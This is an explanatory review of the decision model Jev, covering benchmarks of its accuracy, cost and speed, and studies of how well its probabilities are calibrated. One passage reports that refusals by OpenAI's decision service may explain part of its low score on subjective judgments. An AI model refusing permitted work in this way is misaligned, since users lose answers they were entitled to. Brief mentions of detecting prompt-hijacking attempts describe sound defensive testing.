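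A fast decision can lose more time than it saves if it is wrong. Duan and colleagues took a customer-service agent that ran on the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and let Jev choose its actions, while DeepSeek still wrote the messages. The median conversation time fell from 267 seconds to 161. But the agent's success rate also fell, from 77.6% to 66.1%, and the slowest 5% of conversations took at least 816 seconds, up from 696. Many of these long conversations were failures in which the agent kept trying to recover from a bad choice.

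### Police reports from Texas

*Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026) more closely matches what TypeSafe recommends. When Texas police record a car crash, they fill in a form and write a short account. The account may include details missing from the form, such as that the driver fell asleep or was on the phone. The state has about 5 million usable accounts from 2017 to 2025, far more than researchers can read.

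Rafe and Das gave Jev 195,857 of the 5 million accounts with 27 questions each, such as whether alcohol was involved or whether someone fled the scene. This cost $30.22, or about 15 cents per thousand accounts, and the median response took 0.20 seconds. At that rate, the whole collection would cost $774. Nearly all of the cost comes from the questions, because each adds about 122 tokens, while a typical account has 89. Asking one more question about all 5 million accounts would cost roughly $26.

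To check Jev's answers, three people with graduate training in transport safety labelled a sample of 400 accounts without seeing its output. They judged only what the text stated. Rafe and Das compared Jev's answers with 2,416 of these judgments, weighted to represent the larger collection. About 90% of the factors Jev flagged were in the text, and it found about 92% of the factors the text contained, for an F1 score of 0.908.

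Some results were much worse than the average. Jev was almost perfect on animals and hit-and-run crashes, but only 29% of the accounts it flagged for an unworn seat belt mentioned one. That percentage is very uncertain because the sample contained just five unworn seat belts. Jev also missed nearly half of the vehicle defects.

Two frontier language models from different companies judged the same accounts. One scored 0.059 higher than Jev overall, and the other scored about the same. Both did much better than Jev on seat belts, defects and intentional crashes, so the accounts contained information that Jev missed. The language models could reason before answering, and Rafe and Das didn't record what the models cost.

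Jev's answers also matched the human readers' much more closely than they matched the boxes on the police forms. On drug involvement, agreement (on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.96 with the readers and 0.48 with the forms. The forms left things out, so a researcher who used them as the answer key would have wrongly concluded that Jev was mediocre at this.

### Jev and its successors on the same questions

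*System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 models, including three commercial decision models. Its table covers 78,362 questions from 87 tasks that don't involve running an agent.

| Model | Accuracy | Median response | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.29 s | $10.38 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 77.4% | 1.45 s | $2.83 |
| Jev 1.13 | 72.6% | 0.32 s | $0.052 |
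| GPT-6 Luna | 71.2% | 1.28 s | $0.143 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 70.9% | 0.30 s | $0.038 |
| OpenAI Decisions API | 68.6% | 0.14 s | $0.111 |

Almeida claims equal intelligence with enormous savings, but in this comparison Jev never achieves both against the same model. Opus costs 200 times as much as Jev, but it is 8.5 points more accurate. Luna is about as accurate as Jev and costs less than three times as much. Jev was 4 to 7 times as fast as the language models in the table. The slowest model in the study, Grok 4.7, took 21 times as long as Jev, which is still well short of 40 times. Chen and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it as low as each model allowed, so longer reasoning would widen the gap in time and probably in accuracy too.

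Among the three commercial decision models, Jev was the most accurate, Microsoft's the cheapest and OpenAI's the fastest. The accuracy gap between Jev and OpenAI's service was widest on subjective judgments, where Jev scored 70% and OpenAI's service 38%. Chen and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, so refusals like those Munot noticed may explain part of this gap. OpenAI's service was better than Jev at forecasting.

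Microsoft and TypeSafe both charge $0.042 per million tokens, but Jev cost 37% more per request than Microsoft's service. At that price, the bills work out to about 1,240 tokens per request for Jev and about 900 for Microsoft. The two services evidently count tokens differently for the same request, so a customer can't compare their costs by list price alone. Deußer and colleagues' figures also suggest a difference in counting, with 218 million tokens for Jev and 135 million for Qwen on the same test questions.

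An ordinary open model, Gemma-4-31B, did at least as well as any of these products. It scored 73.9% when a program read its probabilities for the option letters. It used 142 seconds of GPU time per thousand requests, which costs about 10 cents at the $2.50 an hour that Li and colleagues assume. That is twice Jev's price, and the cost would be higher if the GPU were ever idle.

The products ranked differently in other tests. Li and colleagues had models choose an agent's next action in 19,663 situations. Cloudflare's Clef was right 77.7% of the time, Jev 76.3%, Perplexity's Decider 72.3% and OpenAI's service 70.6%. Decider lost some points because it couldn't accept the longest inputs. OpenAI's service again cost more than twice as much as Jev, at $0.29 per thousand situations compared with $0.13.

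*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) found no clear difference between Jev, OpenAI's service and Decider on 1,273 medical exam questions. Clef scored 3.5 points lower than Jev, and Microsoft-Decision-1 scored 8.7 points lower. GPT-6 Luna, on its low reasoning setting, scored about 6 points higher than Jev.

Fastino's own paper, *GLiDE* (2026), reports that version 1.2 of its Glide model scored 72.5 on one version of a leaderboard that includes hidden questions, well ahead of Jev 1.14 (66.2), Google's Gemini Decision 1 (66.0), Microsoft-Decision-1 (62.1) and OpenAI's service (60.3). But on *StreamDecisionBench* (2026), which measures decisions about text that keeps changing, Glide's median response took 5.55 seconds, and its answers were out of date almost half the time. That test may have used a different version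 of Glide.

Companies with labelled examples may not want any of these products. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) tested decision models on tasks from 24 published language-processing papers, in place of the papers' own methods. Clef, OpenAI's service and Microsoft-Decision-1 each did worse than the original methods on all 17 test sets where the researchers tried them. The researchers had written the requests for Jev, which may have slightly disadvantaged the other three.

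### What the tests can't settle

In the tests, Jev usually answered within half a second, as TypeSafe says it does. Typical times ranged from 0.20 seconds in the crash study to 0.48 at Jevals, including an unknown amount of network delay. Duan and colleagues timed other decision models on their own machines, without that delay. All of them were faster than Jev on inputs of up to about 1,000 tokens, but those with 27 billion parameters were slower than Jev from about 2,000. These models ran on consumer graphics cards, so better hardware would change the input length at which Jev becomes faster. A fair comparison would require running Jev and the other models on the same hardware, which TypeSafe doesn't allow.

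The products also change faster than researchers can test them. Most of these results are for Jev 1.13 and Microsoft's first decision model, both of which have successors. Li and colleagues tested OpenAI's service while it was in beta. They also repeated 2,783 of Jev's decisions five days later, with no update announced in between, and about 100 came out differently.

Average accuracy can stay stable despite changes like these. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presented the same questions with the options in eight different orders. Accuracy hardly moved, but the set of questions that two versions of Jev got wrong in at least one order grew by 27% to 29%. A gap of one or two points, such as the one between Jev and Microsoft's model in Chen and colleagues' table, is therefore a weak reason to choose one product over another.

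Public test questions are a problem for every model here because the answers may have been in its training data. The crash study is an exception, since Rafe and Das used restricted police records and collected new labels. However, it covers only one kind of text in one state and includes no other decision model.

Tests also can't show whether Jev's price will last. Almeida concedes that TypeSafe can't prove it isn't subsidising the service, although he expects the price to fall. Outsiders don't know the model's size or hardware, so they can't estimate what a request costs the company.

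## Whether the probabilities can be trusted

TypeSafe promotes Jev's probabilities at least as much as its speed. At launch, Almeida promised "calibrated probabilities and confidence scores" with every answer, but published no measurement of calibration. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, points out that TypeSafe's own tests used the predictions of large external models as the reference. paddo (2026), in *The Thirty-Cent Judge*, identifies them as GPT-6 and Fable 5.1. Agreement with those models doesn't show that Jev is calibrated. If they give a probability of 0.9 to answers that are right 70% of the time, a model that matches them perfectly is just as overconfident.

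### What expected calibration error measures

A single ticket can't show whether 0.8 was the right probability for it. Testers therefore sort many answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{share right}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\,\right|$$

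Here *N* is the number of answers, *B* the number of groups and *n*<sub>b</sub> the number of answers in group *b*. Suppose a model sorts 100 tickets.

| Confidence | Tickets | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

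The ECE is 0.05, which sounds good, although the answers in the first group are wrong more often than they are right.

The number of tickets also matters. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.04 on these 100 tickets, because a group of 20 rarely has exactly 12 right answers. Sharma and colleagues allow for this by simulating a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences 200 times and comparing the real model's ECE with the simulated model's. Chance alone can produce a ratio of up to about 1.5, so the model in the table might be perfectly calibrated.

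ECE's more serious weakness is that it usually tests only the top option in choice questions. Suppose a model gives every ticket 0.7 for billing, 0.3 for account and 0 for technical. If 70 of 100 tickets belong to billing and the other 30 to technical, the ECE is zero. But the probabilities for account and technical are swapped, so a program that forwards tickets rejected by billing to the second choice will misroute all 30. Errors can also cancel within a group. A model looks calibrated if it returns 0.8 for equal numbers of easy tickets, which it always gets right, and hard tickets, which it gets right 60% of the time.

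### Why the published figures conflict

Deußer and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.028 across 279,925 of Jev's choice answers from 22 datasets, and they call the probabilities well calibrated. Maier reports a study from Jev's first days that found an ECE of 0.246, the worst of all the models it tested, including language models. Mukkunnoth compared this same figure with Laya's.

Most of the difference could come from the choice of datasets. Three large datasets supply 63% of the answers used to calculate the 0.028, and Jev does well on all three. The average is 0.061 when every dataset counts equally, and individual results range from 0.003 for identifying languages to 0.279 for Emotion. Calibration is worst where accuracy is low, almost always because Jev is overconfident, so a benchmark with a few hard datasets could easily produce a figure of 0.246.

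The type of question matters too.

| Questions | Type | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 datasets pooled | Choice | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| Banking77 | Choice | 0.087 | 0.094 | 0.267 |
| Emotion | Choice | 0.279 | 0.249 | 0.401 |
| 8 datasets pooled | One noul per request | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| Many possible labels per text | Several nouls per request | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |

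Jev's probabilities for single noul questions were slightly too low, averaging 0.465 when the answer was yes 51.8% of the time. When Deußer and colleagues asked about many labels at once, such as 28 emotions, the probabilities were much too high, averaging 0.209 when the answer was yes only 4.1% of the time. Jev answers each question separately, so it can't take into account that a message rarely expresses more than one or two emotions.

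A third possible cause is the definition of confidence. Deußer and colleagues used the highest probability as the confidence. Jev also returns a separate confidence value. With *K* options, this value is lower than the highest probability *p* by (1 − *p*)/(*K* − 1). On a yes-or-no choice with *p* = 0.8, it is 0.6. A tester who treated this value as a probability would find a gap of 0.2 even in a perfectly calibrated model. With 77 options, the two numbers are nearly identical.

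Maier gives neither the datasets behind the 0.246 nor the definition of confidence, so the cause can't be identified. Hard datasets would explain the size of the error but not Jev's last place. In Deußer and colleagues' test, Jev and Qwen had nearly the same average error over 33 datasets, at 0.074 and 0.075, while Gemma's was much higher at 0.184. Something else must have put Jev last in Maier's comparison, perhaps better competitors or a different definition of confidence.

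The result of Deußer and colleagues deserves more weight because they published every response, and a separate test closely matched one part of it. Islam, a data engineer at Verne, ran 1,232 Banking77 messages through Jev and measured an ECE of 0.086, against their 0.087. But nobody should expect 0.028 on their own data. Islam's figure is also an average over uneven results, since answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, while those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 44% of the time.

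Other studies found Jev underconfident. Sharma and colleagues found this on every question about their support tickets and phishing emails, though Jev was overconfident at recognising the intent behind harmful prompts. On the Texas crash reports, Rafe and Das measured a calibration slope of 1.63. A slope above 1 means that the probabilities are too close to 0.5. Ignoring any overall shift, an answer of 0.80 (odds of 4 to 1) should have been about 0.91 (odds of 4 to the power of 1.63, or about 9.6 to 1).

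Customers cannot apply one general correction to Jev's probabilities. As a rough pattern, Jev is more likely to be overconfident than underconfident on public datasets with many overlapping labels, and the reverse is true on questions with a clear cue in the text.

### Propositions with a known probability

Most tests require estimating the correct probability from many labelled cases, and some of the labels are wrong. For a fair coin or die, the correct probability follows from the description, so neither wrong labels nor differences between customers' data can explain an incorrect estimate. Molas cites a test in which Jev gave a fair coin a 92% probability of landing heads. In a similar test that Islam cites, Jev picked face 1 in all 400 trials with a fair die, at an average probability of 82.9%, and was right 19% of the time.

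*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) turned the idea into a dataset, Sys1Cal-v1, of 92 probability problems written in several equivalent ways, for a total of 365 items. The easiest problems give the probability directly. Others give counts, such as 800 objects of one kind and 200 of another, and the hardest require Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

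Porcedda asked about each proposition as a noul, as a choice between "False" and "True", and as a score with ten levels from "Completely false" to "Completely true". The score's probability is the average level, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Porcedda gave the model each item ten times, and the table shows the average distance between the mean answer and the true probability. The last column shows how far apart the answers were when only the presentation of a problem changed.

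| Model and question type | Distance from the true probability | Distance between equivalent versions |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, noul | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Jev, score | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Jev, choice | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| SemIf, choice | 0.37 | 0.12 |

The noul result is respectable for a model that can't do arithmetic, but the choice result is poor. Jev's average error on choice questions was only slightly below 0.25, which is what a program that always returned 0.5 would get if the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Jev's errors on these questions were mostly towards "True". When the true probability was a half or more, Jev tended to return something very high.

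Porcedda's explanation is that Jev has a third answer, "uncertain", which a choice between two options leaves no room for. If the hidden probabilities are *T*, *U* and *F*, for true, uncertain and false, then the choice question drops *U* and rescales the rest:

$$P_{\text{choice}}(\text{True}) = \frac{T}{T+F}$$

In Porcedda's example, *T* = 0.400, *U* = 0.367 and *F* = 0.233. Dropping *U* gives 0.400/0.633 = 0.632, so a proposition that is probably false comes out as probably true. To estimate the hidden values, Porcedda takes *T* from the score question and fits a curve for *U*:

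$$U = T^{0.530}(1-T)^{1.011}$$

The curve accounts for 83% of the variation in Jev's choice answers. Running it backwards turns a choice answer into a better estimate, reducing the average distance from the true probability from 0.24 to 0.12. Porcedda also tries giving a range from *T* to *T* + *U* in place of one number. The true probability lies within the range or an average of 0.07 outside it, but the range is 0.29 wide on average, so this test is easier to pass. Porcedda appears to have fitted and tested the curve on the same items, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

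The fit is better evidence of a regular distortion than of a suppressed "I don't know". For a fair coin, doubt should leave true and false equally likely, so dropping it should give 0.5. Porcedda's curve instead takes all the doubt from the false side (*T* = 0.50, *U* = 0.34, *F* = 0.16), which gives a choice answer of 0.76. A preference for the word "True", or for the second of two options, could produce the same curve. Swapping the options or asking about the opposite proposition would help distinguish these explanations. Porcedda concedes that the analysis describes how Jev behaves and doesn't prove that Jev represents a third truth value.

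Sharma and colleagues report a result that fits badly with the idea that Jev's answers hide a lot of uncertainty. They deleted the line giving the customer's tier from their support tickets, so that two priority levels fitted equally well. A calibrated model would have given each level a probability of about 0.5. Jev gave 0.89 to the level it rated most likely, while the open model Kev divided its probability between the two.

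### Do related answers fit together?

Some errors in probabilities can also be detected without knowing the right answer. If a model puts the chance that a ticket is urgent at 70% and the chance that it isn't at 60%, at least one of those numbers must be wrong, because they should add up to 100%.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) looked for such contradictions in 160 items. In 100 items, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other 60 are medical research questions whose answer is yes, no or inconclusive. For each item, they asked three questions about each of the three possible labels: whether it applies, whether it doesn't, and whether one of the other two does. The tenth question was which label applies. They stated in every question that exactly one label was correct. They also put the questions to Qwen3.8-27B and obtained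 its probabilities in two ways: from its scores for the words "yes" and "no", and by having it write the probabilities out.

| | Jev | Qwen, from word scores | Qwen, written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount by which a statement and its negation miss a total of 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs that miss by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with both answers on the same side of 0.5, out of 480 | 32 | 200 | 57 |

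Jev was the most consistent on average. Small random differences between identical requests account for only about a fifth of its 0.064 inconsistency, and the rest is systematic. Jev tends to overestimate the probability that any given label applies, so its probabilities for the three labels add up to 1.14 on average. Its noul and choice answers for the same label also differ by 0.09.

TypeSafe has never promised this kind of consistency. According to Li and colleagues, its documentation explains that a choice compares the listed options with one another, while a noul evaluates a statement by itself. That is a fair warning, but the customer still has two probabilities for the same event. If a program blocks messages when the probability of fraud exceeds 0.5, rewriting the question to ask whether a message is *not* fraud could change the outcome for uncertain messages, where Jev's contradictions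 are largest.

A model can pass all these checks and still give wrong probabilities. For example, it would pass if it gave every label a probability of one third and every negation two thirds, whatever the input. The comparison also includes only one language model, Qwen, which had to answer without reasoning.

### Several correct options

The probabilities of the options in a choice question must add up to 1. If two of ten options are correct, each could get 0.5. Munot tested whether Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's service split the probability in roughly this way on three datasets. The datasets require choosing the tools for a task, the passages that support an answer, and the articles of the human-rights convention that a state violated.

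In one example, the question is whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older, and the model has to choose from ten passages all those that support the answer. One passage gives Rubin's date of birth and another gives Sharapova's, and both are needed. Jev gave the first a probability of 0.93 and the second 0.07. Across whole datasets, the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities given to correct options was 58 to 74 percentage points for Jev and 55 to 61 for the other two.

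This isn't necessarily a calibration error. One correct option may be more relevant than another, and it makes little sense for probabilities to total 1 when several options can be correct. On lists with a single correct option, Jev's ECE was only 8 points for the tools and 3 for the court cases. But differences in relevance can't explain the results for Munot's lists of five identical copies, where the gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated copies averaged 17 to 26 points for Jev and 37 to 79 for the others.

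Choosing a cutoff is difficult in practice. An example in TypeSafe's documentation accepts every option with a probability above 0.25, which would have missed the passage about Sharapova. Munot looked for the single cutoff that most often selected exactly the correct options. On the lists of ten, it was between 0.02 and 0.08, and even then Jev got the full set right in only 52% to 62% of cases.

The obvious remedy is to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each option, but this did worse. Jev's best results fell to between 29% and 44%. For the tennis question, it gave the two passages 0.31 and 0.14, perhaps because neither settles the matter alone. The yes-or-no answers also show that ECE can make a model look better calibrated than it is. The three models had errors of 3 to 9 points across all answers, but around half or more of those answers were below 0.1, and nearly all of these low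 answers were about wrong options, which are easy to reject. Excluding the answers below 0.1 raised the errors to between 8 and 18 points.

### Two decimals and the problem with zero

Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, which doesn't matter for most tickets but does for rare events. Rafe and Das found that the smallest probability Jev gave was higher than the actual frequency of several things they were looking for. Suppose one crash report in 1,000 mentions a seizure and Jev never gives a probability below 0.01. Adding up its probabilities over 5 million reports would suggest at least 50,000 such reports when there were 5,000. An analyst can correct the total by replacing 0.01 with the frequency found in labelled reports. But every report that Jev gave 0.01 would still have the same probability, whether its real chance was 1 in 200 or 1 in 100,000.

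According to Li and colleagues, Rafe and Das found no zero probabilities in 2.4 million answers, probably because their crash study mostly used yes-or-no questions. Zeros have been common in tests of choice questions. A long list of options needs them, because if each of 77 options got at least 0.01, the top one could get at most 0.24.

A zero on the correct option is a different matter. In Islam's test this happened with 6.2% of messages. An early public benchmark found it in 16% of cases on Emotion, according to Maier. If Jev rounds normally, 0.00 means less than 0.005. A question with six emotions can have at most five zeros, so a calibrated model would have a zero on the correct one in fewer than 2.5% of cases. Jev's rate was more than six times that. Part of the excess may be the dataset's fault, because its labels come from the hashtags that people put on their messages, and these can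 be misleading. (Islam's 6.2% is harder to judge. With 77 intents, many tiny probabilities can add up to something substantial.)

Maier also reports a Brier score of 0.846 for Emotion (lower is better). Assuming the usual sum over all six options, a program that ignored the message and gave each emotion a probability of one sixth would have scored 0.833. Jev picked the right emotion far more often than chance, but scored slightly worse than that program because it put too much probability on its wrong answers.

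Zeros also cause problems in later calculations, because a program that multiplies a zero probability by other evidence gets zero however strong that evidence is. Islam notes that no threshold can recover a correct option that has a probability of zero. Falling back on Jev's second choice cannot recover it either.

### What "can't hallucinate" covers

Almeida's claim that Jev "can't" hallucinate is true of the format of its answers, since Jev can only return an option from the caller's list. A program that uses Jev therefore needs no code to handle misspelt team names or apologies in place of an answer.

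However, "hallucination" usually means that a model presents something false as true. Jev can do that whenever it picks a wrong option, and its confidence often gives no warning. Maier calls the "zero hallucinations" slogan "less a safety property than a description of the output format".

The clearest cases of misleading probabilities are questions where every option is wrong. Munot gave Jev and d1 lists without a correct option, and both chose an option every time, with an average confidence of 0.49 to 0.87 depending on the model and dataset. When Sharma and colleagues removed the right team from the options for their tickets, Jev stayed nearly as confident as when the right team was listed. The ticket then goes to the wrong team and the log shows a valid team name with a high probability, whereas a garbled answer from a chat model would have caused an error message.

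Adding a "none of the above" option helps more on some tasks than on others. Jev chose it on only about half of Sharma and colleagues' unanswerable tickets. Deußer and colleagues used CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant, covering 150 intents, and included an option for requests that fit none of them. Jev chose that option for 77.6% of those requests, and was right 94.1% of the time when it chose the option. Developers should include the option but still test how often Jev uses it.

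### Before acting on a threshold

The first section described a rule for setting a threshold based on the harm each kind of error does. Sharma and colleagues tried rules of this kind on Jev, and the rules backfired. For phishing emails, they assumed that a missed attack is as bad as 20 false alarms, so a program should flag any email whose probability of being phishing is above 1 in 21, or 4.8%. Jev gave nearly all the harmless emails a probability above that threshold, so the program flagged 498 of 500 emails, about half of which were legitimate.

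They also scored wrong priorities for support tickets, with a penalty of 2 points for each level too low and 1 point for each level too high. Taking Jev's top answer gave a penalty of 1,080 points per 10,000 tickets. Using its probabilities to choose the priority with the lowest expected penalty gave 2,300, because Jev's underconfidence led the program to raise priorities that were already right. For the 4-billion-parameter version of Kev, whose top answers were much worse, the same method reduced the penalty from 8,980 to 5,000.

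Even where the probabilities are inaccurate, they are still good for ranking answers from more to less reliable. In Deußer and colleagues' test on Banking77, Jev was 79.7% accurate overall and 96.3% accurate on the half of its answers with the highest probabilities. Molas therefore advises treating Jev's outputs as scores, and checking them on one's own data before relying on them as probabilities.

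The developer first collects a few hundred cases from the system that will use Jev and has someone label them. Public datasets are a poor substitute because Jev's errors vary between datasets. The developer then compares Jev's probabilities with the labels, separately for each question.

The next step is to choose a threshold for each question. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Saha (2026) warns that many people keep the default of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. The default can be too low or too high. Deußer and colleagues found that the best thresholds for the 28 emotions were mostly high, with a median of 0.86. In their test on attempts to hijack an AI, Jev missed half the attacks at 0.50, yet it gave an attack a higher probability than a harmless prompt 98% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught more. Choosing thresholds on 1,000 examples raised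 the F1 score for unfair contract terms from 0.50 to 0.75. It made no difference for void clauses in German contracts, because Jev couldn't tell them from valid ones well enough.

The developer should check the chosen threshold on labels not used to choose it. To be 95% sure that fewer than one in twenty accepted answers is wrong, the developer needs 59 accepted answers with no mistakes, or more if there are any. On Banking77, Islam estimated that 58% to 60% of messages could skip human review at a target of 95% accuracy. Overall accuracy is misleading for something rare, such as a seizure in a crash report, because answering "no" every time would be almost perfect. Rafe and Das look only at the reports that Jev flags and calculate how many of those a person must read.

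A program that calculates expected costs needs corrected probabilities, though one that only compares answers with a threshold doesn't. The simplest correction is temperature scaling. Customers can't see Jev's raw numbers, but they can get the same effect by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and dividing each result by the total. With *T* = 1.5, answers of 0.90 and 0.10 become 0.81 and 0.19. In Islam's test, fitting *T* on 50 labels reduced the typical ECE on other messages from 0.092 to 0.059, and with 400 labels it fell only to 0.058. Rafe and Das used more flexible corrections and reduced their ECE from 0.0231 to 0.0069.

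Temperature scaling doesn't change a probability of zero, so it also can't lower a probability of 1.00 when all the others are zero. In Islam's test, 41% of answers had a confidence of 1.0, and one in forty of those was wrong. If such a mistake would be serious, a person should read a random sample of Jev's highest-confidence answers. The results of all these checks apply only to the question wording and model version tested, so the developer has to repeat the checks when either changes.
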